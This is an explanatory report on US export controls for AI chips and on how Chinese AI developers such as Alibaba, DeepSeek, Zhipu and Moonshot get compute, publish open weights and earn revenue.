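# AI developers outside the United States: their chips, clouds and open models under US export controls

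## Chips, clouds and model weights: what a frontier AI developer depends on

US export controls on AI chips limit which processors, and which machines for making them, companies may sell to China and a number of other countries. According to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, the earliest controls applied to chipmaking equipment and particular companies. In October 2022 the US government extended them to advanced AI chips in general, and it has since both tightened and loosened them. Developers in China and elsewhere build advanced AI models under these rules, and some publish their models for anyone to download.

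An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, which a chip can split into thousands of small calculations and do at the same time. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Huawei's Ascends are all accelerators. Compute means the computing power available for AI. A frontier developer, one whose models are among the most capable, needs tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips.

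### The layers of production

A chatbot depends on seven layers: chip design, fabrication, memory, chip software, the data centre, the model and its distribution.

Nvidia dominates chip design. Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66% of the computing capacity in use. Google came second, mostly with chips for its own data centres, and Amazon and AMD held smaller shares. Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, made roughly 6% of the chips of 2025. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* explains that designing a chip also takes specialised software, called electronic design automation, and reusable blocks of circuitry that vendors license out. Four of the five largest designers are American, so the US government can act on chip design by regulating what its own companies may sell.

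The key companies in chip fabrication are outside the United States. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD send their designs to the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which makes nearly all of the world's AI chips. TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest features onto silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. The United States and several allies restrict exports of these machines, and US rules also apply directly to foreign factories. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that, under a rule in force since 19 November 2026, fabricators and packaging firms anywhere need a US licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has approved or authorised status. Huawei depends on a separate Chinese manufacturing chain because of such controls.

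An AI accelerator's processor, or logic die, is the piece of silicon that does the calculating. It sits next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of stacked memory dies and connected to the processor by thousands of tiny wires. The processor can work only as fast as this memory supplies it with data. HBM is the most expensive component of an AI chip, and Epoch AI judged it perhaps the tightest constraint on production in late 2025. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make most of it. The US has controlled HBM sales to China since December 2024.

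Chip software turns a model into instructions that the hardware can carry out, and divides the work among many chips. Nvidia's version, CUDA, owes much of its strength to a feedback loop described in Epoch AI's study of Huawei. Frontier developers push the chips to their limits and expose bottlenecks, which Nvidia then fixes in software or in the next chip design. Huawei's counterpart, CANN, first appeared in 2018 and is much less mature. Developers keep using American chip software mainly because of habit and accumulated engineering work. A developer that leaves Nvidia has to rework code that already runs well.

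AI developers also need data centres, which supply power, cooling and fast networks to the chips inside them. Cloud companies rent out the use of these chips, and even the leading American developers mostly rent. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and use the data centres of Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). All five companies are American. Based on customs and production records, Epoch AI's *AI chips* collection finds that 72% of AI compute since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, counting the chips that China makes itself. A company that may not import a chip could still use one over a network, so the November 2026 rule covers the remote use of American chips in other countries. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues and enforces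 the controls, released the rule but said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it (BIS, 2026).

The last two layers are the model and its distribution. Epoch AI's list of five top frontier developers consists of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceXAI, all American companies or parts of one. They reach users through their own apps, through interfaces that let other software send requests to a model, and through cloud companies that host the models for their customers. The US government has the least control over these layers. A January 2025 rule created an export control on model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but the November 2026 rule removed it. The remaining control is largely commercial, since a company that keeps its weights on its own servers can refuse a customer.

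### Training, experiments and inference

Developers use compute for training, experiments and inference. Training runs a model over huge quantities of data and gradually adjusts its numerical weights. The final training run, which produces the released model, can occupy tens of thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Experiments come before the final run and include trial runs that show how a design behaves as it grows, the generation of artificial training data, and basic research. Inference is running a finished model to answer requests.

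The final training run takes only a small part of a developer's compute. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, with about $500 million going to the final runs of models it released and the rest to experiments and other research. According to press reports collected by Epoch AI, OpenAI spent another $1.8 billion on inference that year. In 2025, inference grew to about half of the company's compute. These figures are all for OpenAI, and a developer that has fewer users or does less research could divide its compute quite differently.

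A shortage of chips has a different effect in each case. A training run of a given size needs a fixed amount of computation, so with half the chips it takes roughly twice as long. The developer can wait, train a smaller model or use less data. It can also move chips to the run from its other work, at the expense of that work. If a final run needs only a tenth of the research computing budget, a developer with a much smaller fleet than OpenAI's could still complete a run of similar size this way.

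That work is mostly experiments, so a developer short of compute tests fewer ideas and makes more decisions without test results. Epoch AI points out that if most of the money goes into finding out what works, a competitor who learns the answer from the frontier could reproduce the result for a fraction of the original cost. The saving depends on how much the competitor can learn, for instance from published papers, and it shrinks as the competitor catches up and has less left to copy. A shortage of experimental compute should therefore hurt a developer trying to take the lead more than one content to follow a few months behind.

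The computing power needed for inference grows with the number of users and the length of the answers they want. When chips run short, a developer has to raise prices, limit use or offer a smaller model. Considering a worldwide shortage in May 2026, Epoch AI expected access to the best models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to cheaper ones. Even a developer with a first-rate model may lose customers this way, and with them the revenue to buy more chips. Inference is easier than training to spread across sites, because separate copies of a model can answer different users, so older or weaker chips remain useful.

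### Counting compute: TPP and H100-equivalents

The number of chips a developer has is a poor measure of its compute, because one chip can do many times the work of another. US rules use total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length (number of binary digits) of the numbers it operates on. Shorter numbers are less precise, but as a rough rule a chip can process twice as many in the same time if they are half as long. Multiplying by the bit length cancels out this gain in speed.

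Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022, can do 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Its total processing performance (TPP), which is that speed multiplied by the bit length, is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Huawei's main chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, reaches a similar speed of 2 petaFLOPS, or 2,000 trillion operations per second, but on 4-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2,000 × 4 = 8,000, about half that of the H100.

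The H100-equivalent (H100e) is a unit for adding up chips of different kinds by converting each to a number of H100s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies the result by the number of chips. The Ascend 950 does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, about half the H100's speed, so a million of them count as roughly 500,000 H100e. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as 2.3 million. Epoch AI notes that the choice between H100e and total processing performance (TPP) usually makes little difference, since speed tends to rise as bit length falls.

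Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* put the world's AI compute at around 20 million H100 equivalents (H100e) in May 2026. At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million (90% interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million), and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five developers on Epoch AI's list, used about 600,000. With one million H100e, a laboratory could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold for the November 2026 rule on remote access as 12 million TPP, which equals only about 750 H100s.

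Both measures rest on the speed that a manufacturer prints on a specification sheet, and they leave out a good deal.

The largest omission from the H100e measure is memory. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. Each counts as one H100e because their processing performance is the same, although the H200 is better for many jobs. Huawei sells two versions of the Ascend 950 that both count as half an H100. They have the same processor, but one moves data to and from memory at 1.6 terabytes per second and the other at 4. The difference matters most in inference, because the chip has to read the model's weights from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer. It also matters more with each generation. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) found in *How Much Progress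 Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that 16-bit computing speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double.

The H100e figure also leaves out networking. In Nvidia's Blackwell systems, the generation after the H100's, each chip can send 900 gigabytes per second to the other 71 in its rack, but only 100 to chips outside it. Two fleets with the same H100e can therefore perform very differently on a job that requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly. Software can matter even more. Epoch AI cites a test by the research firm SemiAnalysis in which the same type of Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of words) per second per chip with one inference program and 9,228 with another. Epoch AI expects the real performance of Huawei's chips to fall below their H100e figure because of CANN, Huawei's software for running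 AI programs on them.

In November 2026 Epoch AI published an alternative index for inference that accounts for memory and the links between chips. It showed the world's capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for plain 8-bit compute. Since two reasonable measures can differ this much, small differences between fleets are weak evidence of which has more capacity. No plausible correction would reverse the order of two fleets if one has twenty times the H100e of the other, but the order is uncertain if the ratio is one and a half and the chips come from different makers.

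### What published weights give a user

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, run the model on their own hardware and adapt it by further training. No company can refuse these users' requests or cut off their service, and once copies have spread, nobody can recall them. Small open-weight models run on a personal computer. Epoch AI argued in its review of 2025 that any frontier capability would probably become widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year, because such small models have followed the best closed ones so quickly.

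Running a frontier model for many people takes the same scarce chips whether its weights are public or secret. When Epoch AI modelled a shortage of inference compute in May 2026, it estimated how much work the world's 3.4 million newest Nvidia chips could do running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that was then the most capable on Epoch AI's index. A developer short of inference compute can release a model's weights and let other companies serve it from their own data centres, though much of the revenue then goes to those companies.

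A developer cannot learn how to make the next model from weights alone, because they come without the failed experiments and often without the training data. Many developers also do not disclose which chips they trained on. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, an analysis by Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open models, found relatively little public information about training hardware and could give only a preliminary overview for open-weight models. An outsider can therefore test a published Chinese model thoroughly and still not know whether it was trained on Nvidia or Huawei chips.

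Two questions follow for developers outside the United States. The first is how they get compute when American companies and American rules control most of the supply. They could buy chips under license, smuggle them, rent compute abroad, or use chips made at home. The second is whether limiting their compute slows their model development, if a final training run needs only part of a developer's chips and a follower can skip many of the leader's experiments.

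## How the US controls on AI chips work

How a developer outside the United States can get accelerators depends on which transactions need a US licence and whether the government will grant one. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets out the rules in the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. To follow them, a seller has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what purpose.

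### Exports, re-exports and transfers

An export sends an item from the United States to another country. A re-export moves it from one foreign country to another, for example when a distributor in Singapore sells an Nvidia server to a buyer in Malaysia. An in-country transfer changes the item's user or use within one foreign country. The item stays under US jurisdiction throughout, so a company with no American owners can break US law by reselling a server it bought legally. Many duties apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden use or user, which includes awareness that one is highly probable (National Law Review, 2026).

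BIS classifies items using the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a short code. Entry 3A090 covers advanced chips, and entry 4A090 covers computers and circuit boards that contain them. Some of this hardware also fits older entries, such as those for encryption. In October 2023 BIS added a paragraph with a code ending in ".z" to nine of the older entries, so that powerful hardware needs the same licence whichever entry it falls under.

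### Classifying a chip

A chip's classification depends mainly on its total processing performance (TPP) and its performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the die in square millimetres. BIS takes the highest speed that the manufacturer claims and uses whichever bit length gives the largest TPP. It leaves out the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros in the data. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the thresholds as they stood after the rules of January 2025:

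| Entry | What it covers | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | The most powerful chips | TPP of at least 4,800; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density of at least 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | Less powerful chips that could still train large models | TPP from 2,400 to below 4,800 and density from 1.6 to below 5.92; or TPP of at least 1,600 and density from 3.2 to below 5.92 |
| 3A090.c | High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sold separately | More than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre |

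3A090 does not cover a chip with a TPP below 4,800 if its maker neither designs nor markets it for data centres, which exempts most gaming hardware. In October 2023, BIS created an exception for faster gaming chips and for data-centre chips in 3A090.b. Sellers could ship these to non-military users in China without a licence if they notified BIS first and BIS did not object within 25 days.

### Chips from foreign factories

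TSMC can make a chip in Taiwan and ship it to Malaysia without it entering the United States. US export controls can still cover that chip under the foreign direct product rule, which treats some foreign goods as American for licensing purposes because of how they were made. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) applied the rule to advanced chips. A chip is covered if it meets the performance thresholds and either the chip itself or the main equipment in the plant that made it is the direct product of specified US software or technology.

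Chip designers depend on American design software, and advanced factories depend on American machines, so few accelerators fall outside this test. In 2022 the rule covered only chips that the seller knew were going to China, directly or inside another product. BIS later extended it to more destinations, and it now applies worldwide. Whether a sale needs a licence still depends on the destination and the buyer.

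### Licence decisions and the Entity List

When a seller applies for a licence, BIS reviews the application under a policy announced for that kind of case. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good reason for an exception. Under a presumption of approval, it grants the licence unless there is good reason to refuse. In case-by-case review, neither outcome is the default. For example, BIS said in 2022 that for chipmaking equipment going to American and allied companies' sites in China, it would weigh the level of technology, the customers and the seller's compliance plans.

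BIS can therefore loosen or tighten the controls without changing a threshold. In January 2026, for example, it began allowing licences for the H200 under certain conditions and capped shipments to China at half of US sales (Federal Register, 2026).

The Entity List restricts exports to named organisations that the US government has reasonable cause to believe are acting, or may act, against US national security or foreign policy. A seller may need a licence to send a listed Chinese organisation even ordinary goods that other Chinese customers can buy without one. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, joined at times by the Treasury, adds names by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change an entry.

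Some entries also carry a "footnote 4", which extends the licence requirement to foreign-made goods based on US technology whenever the listed organisation takes part in the transaction. In October 2022, BIS attached this footnote to 28 Chinese entries, including the AI companies SenseTime, iFlytek and Megvii. A year later, it listed two Chinese developers of advanced chips and their subsidiaries with the same footnote. A foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) then needed a licence before sending these companies chips they had designed themselves, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

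A listed company can try to buy through a subsidiary that is not on the list. On 30 September 2025 BIS began automatically applying the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed organisations. It then suspended this change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

### October 2022: limits for a whole country

Before October 2022, the US government relied mostly on the Entity List and on bans on military uses. In 2015, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened controls on China's National University of Defense Technology and several supercomputing centres because the university had used American processors in two supercomputers that the US government linked to nuclear weapons work. Under such measures, other Chinese buyers could still order the same processors. BIS argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military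 research made it hard for sellers to know where a product would end up.

The October 2022 rule required a licence to sell the most powerful chips to any buyer in China, and BIS reviewed most applications with a presumption of denial. The rule also required licences for many items going into Chinese supercomputers, which BIS defined by speed and physical size. The chip controls took effect two weeks after BIS released the rule. BIS later defended this timing by saying that six months' notice would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and chipmaking machines.

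### October 2023: the H800 and the headquarters test

The first version of 3A090 applied only if a chip met two conditions at once. Its TPP, a name that BIS adopted only in 2023, had to reach 4,800, and it had to exchange at least 600 gigabytes per second with other chips. Nvidia kept the processors of its A100 and H100 almost unchanged, slowed their links and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. For the H800 the sums are short:

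- **Processing:** the H800 has the H100's 8-bit speed and therefore the same TPP, 15,832, which is 3.3 times the limit (15,832 ÷ 4,800).
- **Links:** Nvidia set the transfer rate below 600 gigabytes per second.
- **2022 rule:** the chip met only one of the two conditions, so 3A090 did not apply.
- **2023 rule:** BIS dropped the link condition, and a TPP of 15,832 was enough on its own to put the H800 in 3A090.a.

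Nvidia also reduced the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, but the chip's 8-bit speed still put it far over the TPP limit of 4,800. To get below the limit, Nvidia would have had to cut the 8-bit speed by about 70%, to under 600 trillion operations per second. It later designed the much slower H20 for export instead.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) made this change and several others. The bureau's reason, as quoted by the trade newsletter Export Compliance Daily, was that chips below the 2022 limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications".

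BIS added performance density to stop a different workaround. According to the law-firm alert *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a buyer might otherwise combine many small chips to match one restricted chip. Suppose a designer divides a chip with a TPP of 8,000 and a die of 800 square millimetres into four. Each quarter has a TPP of 2,000, well below 4,800. But its density is still 10, because speed and area have shrunk by the same factor, so 3A090.a still covers it.

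Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate how much the stricter thresholds widened the gap in TPP between the fastest Nvidia chip on the market in 2025 and the fastest that Nvidia could export without restriction. The gap would have been 3.54-fold under the 2022 rule and was 23.6-fold under the rules of January 2025. Approval of the H200 brought it back to 3.54-fold, since the H200 has the same TPP as the H800. These ratios compare single chips and do not account for memory or for how many chips anyone could buy.

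Under the 2022 controls, traders in third countries could also import chips and send them on to China. BIS therefore extended the licence requirement to countries it already treated as security or missile-proliferation risks, except close US partners. It normally reviewed applications for the newly covered countries with a presumption of approval.

A Chinese company could also buy chips for a subsidiary or data centre abroad. BIS responded with a headquarters test, under which a sale anywhere in the world needs a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Squire Patton Boggs' *Semiconductor and Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) says the aim was to stop such companies from training models on servers they set up in other countries. The test clearly covered Chinese companies that owned the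 chips, but it was disputed whether it also covered those that rented them until BIS issued a separate rule in November 2026.

### Chipmaking machines, memory and foundries

Limits on finished chips give China a reason to make its own, so the October 2022 rule also covered certain chipmaking machines, under entry 3B090. Under a much broader requirement in the same rule, exporters need a licence for any item subject to the regulations, however ordinary, if they know it will help a Chinese factory make advanced chips. Neither requirement covered foreign machines with no American technology. BIS partly closed this gap by requiring US citizens and companies to get a licence before they supply or service such machines for advanced chip production in China.

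In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the list of controlled machines. According to Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023), BIS placed the new items in entries 3B001 and 3B002. With few exceptions, manufacturers use these items only for processors of the 16/14-nanometre generation or later, or for chips with non-planar transistors, whose structure rises above the silicon surface. BIS was trying to avoid restricting trade in tools for older chips, but many tools can be used for both older and newer chips, which is why the use-based requirement matters.

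A Chinese designer could still buy HBM from South Korea or the United States for its own accelerators. BIS restricted these sales in December 2024 through 3A090.c. Del Sozzo and colleagues read the rule as generally allowing memory of the older HBM2 standard and restricting HBM2e and everything newer. The rule does not cover memory that the manufacturer has packaged with a processor, because BIS judges that product by the processor's performance.

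The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended US jurisdiction over foreign-made chipmaking equipment. BIS also added organisations to the Entity List for their role in advanced computing and chipmaking.

BIS can act more quickly by telling individual companies in writing that certain shipments need a licence. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported that BIS had sent such letters to American equipment makers about the Chinese manufacturer Hua Hong, which was not under trade sanctions at the time. Such a letter can cover a single factory, and BIS does not have to publish it, so outsiders may not know how far the restriction goes.

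Foreign foundries were another way round the limits. Since 2022 a Chinese designer that uses American design software has needed a licence to send an advanced AI chip design abroad for production. But a foundry may have to rely on its customer's word about what the chip will do and who will receive it. Since January 2025 BIS has required foundries and packaging companies to presume that any chip made on an advanced process is a data-centre chip under 3A090.a. There are three ways to overcome this presumption, which involve designers that BIS has approved, designers that meet criteria for authorisation, or approved packaging companies (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The November 2026 rule narrowed these options for designers located in, or controlled from, countries to which AI chip exports need a licence.

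### The AI Diffusion Rule

By early 2025 the controls covered China and a group of riskier countries, but companies could still build very large clusters in most of the world without a licence. The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS published on 15 January 2025, was meant to let the US government influence where those clusters were built. It required licences worldwide, on terms that varied by country group. A customer could import chips with a combined TPP of up to 26.9 million a year without a licence, equivalent to about 1,700 H100s with a TPP of 15,832 each.

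The Bureau of Industry and Security limited the rule's control on model weights, entry 4E091, to closed models, so a developer could still publish open weights.

Companies and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes confusion in that period over which parts were still valid, because some restated older guidance. On 19 November 2026, BIS formally removed most of the rule, including the entry for model weights, but kept the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips.

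The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) carried out the removal and introduced narrower measures instead: controls on remote access and a licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely points of diversion. Under Executive Order 14434, BIS now writes "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where it used to write "artificial intelligence". An "advanced SI semiconductor" is an ordinary AI chip, and the term does not indicate how capable a model is.

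### What BIS can check after a sale

BIS gets most of its information at the time of sale, from the manufacturer's specifications, the licence application and the customs filing. Since 2023 exporters have also had to write a controlled chip's classification on the invoice, so later holders can see that they need permission to pass it on. These documents don't show where the chip is a year later.

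US officials can visit a buyer to check that it has the chips, but in many countries they need the host government's cooperation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China* describes an October 2022 policy under which the United States may tighten restrictions on companies whose government blocks such checks. This gives governments a reason to cooperate. Even a successful visit shows only that the chips were there on the day of the visit.

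Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the controls depend on abilities they do not provide. The government would need to verify who uses a chip and for what after its sale, detect diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent compute or assembling it from weaker chips. Since Ansari wrote in April 2026, BIS has required sellers to find out whom a foreign data centre serves, but it still depends on the data centre's own customer records.

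A chip could in principle report on its own use. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but those counters are meant for finding faults, and an owner who controls the chip's software could interfere with them. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop tamper-resistant metering, and another four years to deploy it widely enough. Until then, BIS has to find diverted chips through shipping records, informants and inspections.

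## How Chinese developers combine models, clouds and open weights

A chip shortage affects companies that own data centres differently from those that rent compute. Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, develop models and run clouds, and Huawei and Alibaba also have their own chips. The start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, mainly make models and get much of their compute from others. Most of these start-ups publish their model weights, which lets other companies sell the same models.

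### Cloud owners and start-ups

Rhodium Group's *Examining China's AI Financing* (2026) describes the start-ups as major customers of the large Chinese clouds, though Zhipu also wants to build its own capacity. Two of the cloud owners, Alibaba and Tencent, hold stakes in most of the prominent start-ups, including Zhipu, MiniMax and Moonshot, according to Caixin Global's *Two Giants Compete for Position in AI* (2025). A start-up may therefore rent chips from a shareholder that also competes with it.

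Chinese companies that own clouds can still struggle to get enough chips for them. Tencent, which runs the messaging app WeChat, cut its investment in 2025 because it had trouble getting AI chips, while Alibaba had its own chips and better access to data centres abroad. Rhodium, a US research firm, expects large Chinese companies to spend 932 billion yuan ($139 billion) on AI infrastructure in 2026, twice the 2025 figure but far below the roughly $800 billion it estimates for the United States. The spending strains even rich companies. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu together had 170 billion yuan of cash left after costs and investment in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 they spent 16 billion more than they brought in.

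The start-ups have no shopping or advertising business to fund them, so they depend on investors. Zhipu, MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion in the first eight months of 2026, according to Rhodium figures in 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026). State funds and related institutions supply about a quarter of direct investment in Chinese AI. Rhodium expects any larger state effort to favour chips over model developers, which would leave the start-ups exposed if the stock market fell.

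### Alibaba and DeepSeek

Alibaba works in nearly every layer of AI production. It has its own chips and rents out computing power from data centres in China and abroad. It also trains the Qwen models, which were downloaded nearly a billion times over three years, according to the South China Morning Post. Customers of its Model Studio service pay by the token for Qwen and for models from Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek, according to Bamboo Works' *Where China's AI models really make money*. Alibaba also uses AI in its own products, including the shopping site Taobao and the workplace app DingTalk. Caixin Global's *What Opportunities Arise From Alibaba and Tencent's Comprehensive Expansion Into AI* (2025) calls the strategy "open source + cloud".

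Alibaba can make money from customers who don't pay for Qwen by renting them the chips to run it. In the second quarter of 2026, Alibaba took in $7.1 billion from AI cloud and computing services, 45% more than a year earlier. These figures come from 张's *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, an article on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn that details an Epoch AI study of how Chinese AI companies make money.

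DeepSeek has no such cloud business. It was founded in 2023 with money from Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund, High-Flyer, and worked mainly as a research laboratory. It is now preparing to list in Shanghai at a reported valuation of $74 billion, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek uses over 70% of its compute for training, which leaves little for serving customers. Other companies do much of the serving, and only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek.

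Alibaba and DeepSeek publish weights under very different conditions. When a customer runs a DeepSeek model on Alibaba's cloud, the customer pays Alibaba for the use of the chips. DeepSeek released its V4-Flash model in July 2026 under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use without payment, so DeepSeek has no claim on that revenue.

### Why developers publish their weights

Developers short of chips reach more users when other companies host their models. On 26 August 2026 Zhipu published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash and offered the model at half price on OpenRouter, a platform where software developers choose among models and the companies hosting them. Other companies began hosting it within hours, and there were 12 outside hosts after a day and 26 by 15 September. Eight of the 26 charged less than Zhipu.

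Over those 20 days, total use of the model on OpenRouter grew by 17%, while Zhipu's share fell from 88% to 22%. For every 100 tokens a day at the start, Zhipu served 88. By the end the total had risen to 117, of which Zhipu served about 26. Other companies' chips therefore handled all of the growth and most of Zhipu's original traffic. This helps a company that cannot serve everyone, but Zhipu also lost most of the sales on that platform. Earlier in the year, Zhipu had looked for partners to share computing power and apologised to users after complaints, according to a New York Times report relayed by Antena 3's *Nici măcar giganţii AI ai Chinei nu-şi dau seama*.

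A free model brings paying customers to a company that owns a cloud. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, compared the arrangement to a hotel, where guests rent a room and pay for extra services instead of building a house. According to the newspaper article *China's AI firms scaled up on open-source models*, running a model on one's own hardware can cost thousands of dollars and takes considerable expertise, so many users prefer to rent. Any other host may also offer Qwen, so Alibaba's advantage is its existing cloud customers.

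Outside developers also improve published models. In a television discussion summarised in Geopolitechs' *A CCTV conversation*, Zhou Jingren of Alibaba Cloud said that around 180,000 models had been derived from Qwen. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) compared 189 official Chinese and American releases with 1,792 models that others had built from them. In every size class, the best derivative repeatedly matched or beat the official release on standard tests, and small models improved the most. Some of that gain is probably due to selection, because the best of many attempts will score well partly by chance or by tuning to the test. The original developer can still study what worked and use it in its next model.

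Published weights can also help domestic chips. Huawei's engineers can tune the Ascend's software for a popular open model without the developer's cooperation, which gives customers who want that model one less reason to insist on Nvidia. This plausibly benefits Huawei and the Chinese government, but it is a weaker motive for a start-up to publish its weights, because a start-up wants whatever chips work best. Epoch AI's *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* found that six leading Chinese developers still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives.

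### Which models stay closed

Alibaba publishes the weights of some models and keeps others closed. In September 2025 it released its first model with a trillion parameters (individual weights) but kept it closed. It later kept Qwen3.6-Plus, a coding model, and Qwen3.5-Omni closed too, although it had published the previous Omni model. Hwang, a reporter at the Korean outlet DigitalToday, described such closed releases as an effort by Alibaba and Zhipu to make money from their newest models. AI Proem's *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* gives a second-hand account that Qwen's leader, Lin Junyang, left after a disagreement with Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, because Lin wanted open models while Wu wanted more revenue.

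In the summer of 2026, very large models came out with open weights again. Forkast lists four releases between 27 July and 25 August: Moonshot's Kimi K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters, DeepSeek's V4-Flash, a Qwen3.8 model from Alibaba with 2.4 trillion parameters, and GLM-5.3-Flash. None came from ByteDance. Alibaba clearly handled the Qwen3.8 release differently from its first trillion-parameter model, but one release does not establish a new policy, and the company can still hold back its next model.

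Some companies also take a middle course between open and closed models, either by restricting commercial use of the weights or by delaying their release. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, applies a condition to companies that sell access to models. If such a company and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over 12 months, it must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison notes that Moonshot calls K3 "open weight" rather than "open source". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights of its larger GLM-5.3 because of the model's hacking abilities.

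### What Chinese developers earn

The Wallstreetcn account draws on an October 2026 study by Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* collection. They estimate that six leading Chinese companies earn about 10% of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The figures below are annualised, meaning they project recent revenue over a full year.

| Company | Main business besides models | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
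|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | Video apps, advertising, cloud | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | Online shopping, cloud | $2.4 billion |
| Zhipu | None | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | None | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | None | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | None | $0.8 billion |
| **All six** | | **$11 billion** |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | None | $105 billion |

Rhodium's estimate is close, at $10.7 billion for seven companies. It gives the same figures for ByteDance and Alibaba, so the two studies probably use some of the same disclosures. The estimates differ for DeepSeek, whose revenue Rhodium puts at only $500 million. The difference matters to investors because Rhodium calculated DeepSeek's valuation at 163 times its revenue, and revenue of $1 billion would lower that multiple to about 74.

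The 10% figure also understates what Alibaba earns from AI. It includes $2.4 billion for Alibaba, mainly from payments for access to models, but Alibaba reported $1.82 billion from AI-related products in the second quarter alone, a rate of about $7.3 billion a year. Using that rate instead would bring the six companies' revenue to about $16 billion, or 15% of the American total. A wider count for ByteDance would raise the share further. The American lead is large on any of these counts, but its size depends on what the count includes.

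Wu and Ho distinguish five sources of revenue: consumer apps, paid access to models, custom work for companies and governments, licence fees, and indirect earnings through cloud and advertising.

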